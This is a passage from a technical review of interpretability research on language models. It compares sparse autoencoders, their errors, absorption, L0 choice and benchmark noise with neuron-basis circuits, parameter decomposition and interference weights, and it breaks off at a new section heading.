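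*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports losses without converting them to compute. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents raised Gemma 2 2B's loss from 2.48 to about 2.60 nats. If Gemma followed the curve above, this would be equivalent to keeping about 40% of its compute. But that curve is only an illustration, and the conversion needs one fitted to comparable models, which researchers often don't have.

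Inserting an SAE also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 49.3% to 44.2% in Gemma 2 2B and from 70.0% to 64.2% in the 9B model, but only from 72.1% to 70.9% in the 27B model. So the damage to a particular ability doesn't necessarily grow with model size.

None of these measures gives the share of a model's mechanisms that an SAE captures. A large model could lose many rarely used mechanisms with little effect on its average loss. Removing information can even lower the loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes reconstructions with lower cross-entropy than the original activations. Adding back the part of the error perpendicular to the prediction gradient, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, raised the loss by 0.33 nats. A reconstruction that improves a model's predictions still changes the model's behavior, so it isn't perfectly faithful.

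### Adapting the model to a fixed SAE

Some of the rise in loss comes from how later layers handle the reconstruction. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the SAE fixed and adjusting the model around it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable matrix product to each frozen weight matrix. They trained these adapters to make the model's predictions with the SAE inserted match those of the original model.

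With Gemma Scope SAEs, the adapters closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss after training on 15 million tokens. In one experiment, adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers.

In these experiments, the adapters came after the SAE and received only its reconstructions, so they could not restore information that the reconstructions had lost. Part of the gap must therefore come from later layers processing the remaining information incorrectly, or failing to compensate for what is missing. Engels and colleagues found that, for one SAE, a linear function of the reconstruction predicted half of the variance in the nonlinear error. They warn that this result may be misleading, because the nonlinear error is calculated using the reconstruction, but it suggests how an adapter could correct some mistakes.

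Larger adapters did better and training had not converged, so the remaining gap does not measure lost information either. Although the loss improved overall, it got worse on 37% of tokens.

Adaptation matters most when several SAEs are inserted at once, as in studies that trace computation across layers. With seven SAEs inserted in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 nats without adapters and 2.78 with them. With 15 SAEs, the loss was still 5.78 nats with adapters.

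A lower loss does not make the SAE's description more complete. Adapters placed after the SAE leave its input, latents and reconstruction error unchanged. The latents now belong to a slightly different model, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be unacceptable for some purposes. When they adapted every layer of Gemma 2 2B to a TopK SAE, single-latent probing accuracy rose from 73.2% to 76.0%, but automated interpretability scores did not improve. They had not yet tested whether adaptation helps find more faithful circuits.

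### Whether a bypass reduces the error

Unlike an adapter, a low-rank bypass can carry information around the SAE. Engels and colleagues suggested low-rank dense side channels as a possible improvement, because the predictability of the error may mean that some subspaces are hard to learn. No published experiment seems to have measured linear and nonlinear error with and without a bypass, but part of the bypass's effect can be worked out from the definitions.

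If researchers add a bypass to a finished SAE and leave the SAE's input unchanged, the bypass can remove linear error but cannot change the nonlinear error, because its output $BAx$ is a linear function of the activation. A full-rank bypass could remove all of the linear error, but a rank-24 bypass could remove most of it only if the predictions $b^*x$ lie mainly in 24 or fewer directions, which researchers could check with the regression they already run.

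Training the SAE and bypass together can change both parts of the error. The bypass that Deng and colleagues trained mostly captured the top principal components. SAEs already reconstruct the first component well and may do the same for the others, so the direct reduction in error could be small. But the bypass also frees slots for other latents, which is similar to raising L0, and a higher L0 lowers both the nonlinear error and the total error.

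Delisle and Tan's rank-one bypass shows this indirect effect. It carries only the first component, so any reduction in error outside that component must come from changes in the sparse code. The reduction was large only in Qwen-2.5-7B, and even there about 22% of the variance outside the component remained unexplained.

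## Whether sparse training finds the model's own features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still describe them with the wrong features, because different combinations of features can add up to the same vector. This would be a problem even in a model with no dense component. Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show that sparse training can miss most of them. But a paper from October 2026 makes a strong case that large SAEs recover many of a model's own features.

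### Shrinking and vanishing features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE simple enough to solve exactly. A model has $n$ features with strengths $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and each strength is independently zero with probability $S$. The model stores them in fewer than $n$ dimensions as $Wx$, where each column of $W$ is a feature's direction. The SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the model's own directions are an optimal dictionary, and the SAE's code is

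$$\sigma(W^\top W x)$$

The dictionary is then correct, but the code can still be wrong. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. The activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it gives the second feature a strength of 0.2 instead of 1.0, omits the third, and makes the first look strongest when it is the weakest. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so the model's later layers cannot recover the original strengths from it either. Some of what the theory counts as the SAE's failure is therefore information that the model itself has lost.

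Features shrink or vanish only when interfering features are active together. As $S$ approaches 1, almost every activation contains at most one feature, and the code becomes exact. This condition is very strict, since with 200 features that are each active 1% of the time, two are active on average. The proof also assumes that no two feature directions overlap positively, and at most $2n$ such directions fit in $n$ dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, there are far more features than that, and their directions have small overlaps of both signs.

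The theory therefore shows that recovery can fail, but not how often it fails in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2026) proves that, under a different statistical model, a particular training algorithm recovers every feature.

Cui and colleagues propose giving some coordinates of the activation more weight in the reconstruction loss. Ideally these would be the coordinates where features interfere least, but those are unknown in a real model, so the method uses high variance as a sign of low interference. On Pythia-160M, this raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers. In a model with outlier dimensions, weights based on variance would favour the outliers. Whitening improved probing scores even though it does nearly the opposite, equalising variances. The gain in interpretability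 scores is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind the weights.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. In one Gemma 2 2B SAE, for example, *A is for Absorption* found separate latents for tokens that start with "l" and with "L". Dalili and Mahdavi showed that splitting can also occur because a feature has several dimensions. Splitting does little harm if users can find all the resulting latents. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it seems to cover.

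For example, in a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to forms of that word, does. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a trained probe uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the S direction.

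Chanin and coauthors then asked Gemma to name the first letter of "short". Ablating latent 1085, the latent for that word, affected the answer far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the S direction from latent 1085, which showed that this latent had absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

Absorption can be reproduced with four perpendicular features of strength 1. In this experiment, a parent feature was active on 25% of inputs and a child feature on 5%. When the two were independent, the sparse autoencoder learned a separate latent for each. When the child appeared only alongside the parent, the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction.

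The sparsity penalty explains why. Separate latents for the pair need an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. If the child's latent represents both features and the parent's latent stays off whenever the child's is active, the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An L1 penalty is also lower for this solution. When both features are active, two latents with a value of 1 add 2 to the penalty, while one latent along the combined direction adds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but in the second, the parent's latent is off for a fifth of the inputs on which its feature is active.

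Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The incentive toward sparsity that causes absorption could also affect dense signals. A signal present on nearly every token is, in effect, a parent of almost every other feature, so parts of it could end up in many sparse latents.

### How a wrong L0 mixes features

An SAE with too few active latents can also mix up features that merely tend to occur together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first tended to appear with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first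 feature's direction. When the first feature was negatively correlated with the others, their latents picked up a negative amount of its direction.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at the same L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

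Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by measuring how much latents' directions overlap with arbitrary activations, since a latent that mixes several features overlaps with more activations. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

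A low L0 could also explain some of the probing gains from a low-rank bypass, because the bypass frees active latents for other features, much as raising L0 would. If so, the gain should shrink when the SAEs with and without a bypass both have an L0 well above 200.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the right L0 and as many latents as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features.

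This test is probably harder than a real residual stream because its features interfere more with each other. If feature directions are random and strengths are equal, interference from 19 other features in 100 dimensions is typically about 44% of a feature's own strength. With 80 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 19%.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions on Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown. The first version kept its random initial decoder. The second could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept its random encoder directions and learned only the thresholds and decoder. The table gives results for layer 12, with explained variance from JumpReLU SAEs and the other scores from BatchTopK SAEs.

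| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test swaps latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

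The restricted decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, but its directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 60% of its length along a perpendicular direction learned in training. The frozen decoder is a weak control for probing because the probe uses only the encoder's output, and the encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is a better control, and its score of 0.65 is 15 points above guessing, compared with 20 points for the trained SAE. Random directions therefore provide most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because some of the roughly 74,000 latents match any given concept by chance.

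Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. Training clearly affects reconstruction, and also editing when the comparison is an SAE whose decoder or encoder is completely frozen. But a high interpretability or probing score is not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's features.

### Noise in the benchmarks

The same SAE can also get different scores when a test is rerun. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the tests' random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

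| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

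For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is almost as large as the score itself. With 500 latents, the noise is smaller, but scores on this test and on spurious correlation removal fell as SAEs trained for longer, which, taken at face value, would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

Chanin also scored 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Scores from probing for one feature with a single latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the dictionary matched the true directions. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents, the correlation was −0.03. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 with 10 latents, though a perfect SAE scored lower on this test than 11 of the trained ones, and −0.64 with 500 latents.

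Small design changes are especially hard to judge. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs with three seeds each, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measure reconstruction. On the five-dataset version of single-latent probing, a different design scored best for each training seed.

These results weaken some of the evidence for new architectures. Deng and colleagues reported that their bypass improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, but the perturbation result should now be treated as very weak evidence. Whitening's 0.055 gain on single-latent probing in TopK SAEs exceeds the noise threshold even for a single comparison, but its 0.011 gain on targeted probe perturbation does not.

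Convincing evidence of better probing would require the larger set of datasets, several training seeds and a comparison with an SAE that has a random encoder. Even then, the evidence would show only that concepts are easier to read from a few latents, which is useful for detecting concepts whether or not those latents match features the model uses.

### How one adjective changes the active latents

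If latents correspond to separate concepts, adding "yellow" before "shovel" should activate latents for the colour and leave most of those for the shovel active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in sentences of the form "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each. They compared only the latents active on the noun itself. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents that were active without them, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

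Bolik and colleagues' detailed results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models of up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends. They applied the later layer's SAE to activations from earlier layers and found that, in the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the layer where they were lost, about 80% of these latents had encoder scores close to zero on the noun and only a few had strongly negative scores, so the signal had mostly faded.

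Absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" could replace one for "shovel", probably explains only part of the loss. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption, but they showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also consider interference between overlapping directions too weak to explain the loss.

Some of the change may be correct, because adding an adjective moves the noun to a later position and changes the word before it, and latents that track either property should change. The measure also counts a barely active latent the same as a strong one. So the 20% to 60% range is not an error rate for SAEs, but it does show that a list of active latents is a poor description of an object's properties, since the list can change greatly while the object stays the same.

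### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the strongest argument that sparse training finds something real. It assumes that a model represents a text $x$ as $Az(x)$. The columns of $A$ are the directions of the atomic features, and $z(x)$ contains their strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. It also assumes that different sparse codes always give clearly different vectors.

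If every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variation, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least $2K$. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could coin one word for the pair, but would then need a second word, meaning "without the pavement", to describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

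An SAE usually has too few latents for all the features, so Peng and colleagues ask which ones it will learn. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. With the right sparsity and a loss close to the best possible, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

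where $C$ does not depend on $m$. A larger dictionary makes $T(m)$ smaller, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall in proportion to $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and even with $C = 1$ the theorem covers only about $\sqrt{m}$ features, or 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. But the theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

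They predicted that many latents in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latent directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. This would be hard to explain if larger SAEs only split latents into narrower ones.

Another prediction was that SAEs trained on different data would share features common to both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched, while the match rate for principal components was typically about 1% and at most 15%.

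The remaining prediction was that a large enough SAE would have latents for both parent and child features. This was true of geographical regions, biological species and the first letters of words. The table shows how often the latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with each of four beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
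| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by the number of latents the SAE has available for these words. With only one, it learns a mixture that fires on all of them. With a few more, it merges the parent with each child, which is absorption. With enough, it can give the parent and each child their own latents. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones. This result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 causes mixing, and it suggests that more latents and a higher L0 may eliminate absorption.

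A shared bias in training could produce the same mistakes in every SAE, so agreement between them doesn't prove they are right. The parent-and-child test is stronger evidence because it uses labelled concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that latents are not atomic. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". On Peng and colleagues' account, such a latent is a mixture that a larger dictionary with the right L0 would separate.

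A more serious limitation is that both models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparison with other texts. A residual stream has a vector for every token and also carries signals such as position and the likely next token. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. Evidence from inside language models is less encouraging, since only 30% of features recurred across seeds in the large SAE that Paulo and Belrose trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. But that figure includes many rare latents, and the theory predicts stability mainly for common ones.

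### Atomic features and the dense component

The assumption that a representation equals $Az(x)$ allows some features to be active on every token, as long as no more than $K$ are active at once, but the theorems' conditions exclude such features. The uniqueness result requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, including combinations without the always-active ones. The recovery result requires that whenever one feature is active, any other has some minimum chance of being inactive. A version for parent and child features relaxes this condition, but it only covers separate families, so it doesn't apply when one feature is the parent of all the others.

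An identity that Peng and colleagues use for parents and children shows what an always-on feature might do. Suppose it has strength $z_0$ and direction $a_0$, and a sparse feature has strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_0a_0 + z_ja_j = (z_0 + \lambda z_j)\,a_0 + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_0)$$

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same tokens. The data can therefore determine when the sparse feature is active, but not how much of the dense direction its latent contains. Such a latent could detect the feature well and still give misleading ablation results, because zeroing it would also change the dense signal.

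Removing the dense part first could bring the remainder closer to the theory's conditions. If so, SAEs of different sizes trained on a residual stream should share more latents when each has a bypass. Delisle and Tan's rank-one bypass had a similar effect across training seeds. Repeating Peng and colleagues' size comparison on a language model, with and without a bypass, would test whether one account can include both atomic features and a dense component.

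## Looking for sparsity in neurons and weights

Adding a bypass or enlarging the dictionary still means training a second model on the first one's activations. Some researchers think this is a mistake, and that the first model's computation is sparse in its own neurons or weights. Activations at one layer aren't enough to determine which directions matter, because two models could produce identical activations there and use them differently afterwards.

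### Neurons as a sparse basis

For each token, an MLP neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture singles out neurons in a way it does not single out residual stream coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) points out that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the MLP's output, where a second matrix has already mixed the neurons together.

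They tested the difference on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should be followed by "are", not "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly the whole gap, making the neuron circuit as sparse as one made of SAE latents. A neuron circuit also has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model.

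This test can't reveal much about dense signals. It replaces each neuron's activation with its average, which preserves any constant contribution the neuron makes. Any signal that raises both verbs' scores equally also cancels out of the gap between them, even if the model depends on it heavily.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues much more broadly that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons group related things. One neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks like two unrelated functions to anyone who sees only the trained neuron. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

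Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer once seemed almost unreadable. He reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same network size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas the superposition account would predict mixtures of unrelated things. The figures for language models are less certain. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

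In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons by looking at their outputs instead of what activates them. They describe a Llama neuron that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, though most of those represented something related to the fact.

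### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

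That is a good result for an intervention in every layer at once. Chen, Engels and Tegmark damaged Llama-3.1-8B far more by inserting only seven SAEs. But a 2.9% rise in loss is not negligible. On the illustrative scaling curve used earlier to convert loss into compute, such a rise from 2.5 nats would cancel the benefit of about 44% of the training compute.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

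- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results depend on the choice of text, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

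Tigges and colleagues did not prune the shared expert, a further MLP that runs on every token, so their test does not measure how much of it the model needs. This is the main gap in their evidence about the dense part of a model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted. This implies roughly 500 always-on neurons per layer, more than the 320 that survived the pruning. When inneratom-ai ranked shared and expert neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss, so it can probably do without some of the shared expert on any given token.

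The same reply measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each a 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the total grew 36-fold. The other families of dense models, which have no router and run every neuron on every token, followed the same pattern to different degrees.

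| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether this counts against Cammarata depends on why we want sparsity. We would expect the share of neurons needed to fall if larger models have more specialised neurons. But someone who wants to understand a computation has to interpret every neuron it uses, which in Gemma 3 27B means about 4,600 in each of 62 layers, compared with 20 to 200 active latents in a typical SAE. The reply measures only how many neurons are needed, not whether each has a single function.

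The choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also have made neurons look more selective than they would in a dense model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens when the router uses fewer experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens as when the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. No one has run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, and its routing depends much less on which token it receives.

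Even perfectly sparse neurons could write a dense component into the residual stream. Suppose 300 neurons are active on each token, a different 300 each time, and each adds a vector of length 1 with cosine similarity 0.1 to a fixed direction $u$. Along $u$, the contributions add up to $300 \times 0.1 = 30$ on every token. If the remaining parts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$. The largest part of the activation is then dense, although no neuron is. The pruning results are therefore compatible with Deng and colleagues' dense component.

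### Writing weights as a sum of components

The architecture fixes how a model is divided into neurons and attention heads, but a computation may span several of them or use only part of one. Parameter decomposition instead looks for units of computation in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs few of them on any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use pieces of rank one, called subcomponents. Each reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$:

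$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top, \qquad W' = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each input, a small trained network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ always keeps its full strength, while one with $g_c = 0$ gets a random strength $r_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes the subcomponents to sum to the original weights, the model with masked weights $W'$ to give the same output as the original, and the importances to be as small as possible.

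The random masks prevent training from treating subcomponents as unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together could mark both as unimportant. Masks of 0.9 and 0.2 leave $4.5 - 1 = 3.5$, which changes the output, so training has to mark both as important.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues left open whether the method would scale to language models and how to group subcomponents that belong to one mechanism.

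*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method uses both random masks and adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position, about 2% of those in use.

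The next table gives the loss with different masks. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

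These figures cover all 24 of the model's attention and MLP matrices, whereas the 10% reported for GPT-4 came from replacing activations at a single layer. The comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size.

Replacing all four MLPs with transcoders raised the loss more than this method did at the same sparsity, but that advantage disappeared when Braun and colleagues trained both methods with the same objective. The methods differed more clearly when their size changed. This method used about the same number of subcomponents when between half and four times as many were available, while transcoders kept splitting their latents. Splitting a mechanism into narrow copies doesn't help this method, because masks would partly switch on all the copies at once and make the mechanism's output too large.

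### Components needed on every token

Two of the subcomponents in the second layer's attention are important on almost every token: one that helps compute queries (96.7% of tokens) and one that helps compute keys (99.8%). The model compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much to attend to them. Together, the two subcomponents make tokens attend to those just before them. Their interaction is strongest at short distances, and when Braun and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply across several heads. Removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

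A reader would learn nothing from a list of texts on which such a piece is active, which is the usual problem with dense latents. But we can describe the function of a weight subcomponent without that list. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that is important on only 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make tokens attend back to the last boundary in the text, so a dense part and a sparse part jointly carry out a conditional computation.

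Parameter decomposition allows pieces like these. The goal is for few pieces to be necessary on each input, and one that is always necessary adds only one to the count of 205. It doesn't displace another piece, because the number of slots isn't fixed, and it doesn't need an opposite partner, because a subcomponent can respond with either sign. The training loss includes a penalty on frequent use, similar to the one Smith and colleagues tried on SAEs, but the two subcomponents remained despite it. Bushnaq and colleagues go further with biases, treating them as a component that is active on every input.

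The method does not explain how the pieces work together. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 on their own, along two interpretable paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb and predicts a pronoun. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust set needed 150 subcomponents, which Braun and colleagues did not try to explain in full, and adversarial masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. The whole decomposition is also fragile. Its divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search but 25 nats after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still matter a lot. Braun and colleagues note that perfect robustness may not be the right goal.

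The experiment also does not show what the dense component in Gemma 2 2B is for. One could decompose that model's weights and check whether the subcomponents that are always needed read from the 24 directions that Deng and colleagues' bypass absorbs. This would require scaling the decomposition well beyond 67 million parameters.

### Interference between weights

Even clean units would have to pass information through a narrow residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with a 4,096-token vocabulary and a residual stream of width 256. They multiplied its matrices to get virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one unit on another, such as an input token's effect on the logit of a possible next token.

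The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions". This continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It exists because of superposition. There are $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, virtual weights from tokens directly to logits, but the two matrices that produce them contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training cannot set each virtual weight separately, so improving some makes others worse.

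The example poses a problem for the view that superposition was a misreading, because tokens and logits are interpretable from the start, so it requires no trained dictionary and no judgement about what a neuron means. It does not refute Cammarata's claim about neurons, since neurons with a single function could still have misleading connections. The model is also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the interference. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that parameter decomposition finds.

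Turner and colleagues ranked virtual weights by their effect on the model's output. Deleting the weakest 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the model has about 331 million virtual weights in this description, compared with 2.9 million ordinary parameters, and nearly half of a random sample helped its predictions on average. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of ordinary parameters.

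## Choosing sparse or dense analysis for a given task

Neuron circuits and parameter decomposition are still new, so researchers today usually choose between an SAE and a method that uses the whole activation, such as a linear probe. The right choice depends on the task, because a gap in an SAE's dictionary can ruin a detector but hardly matter to someone looking for hypotheses.

### Discovering unknown concepts

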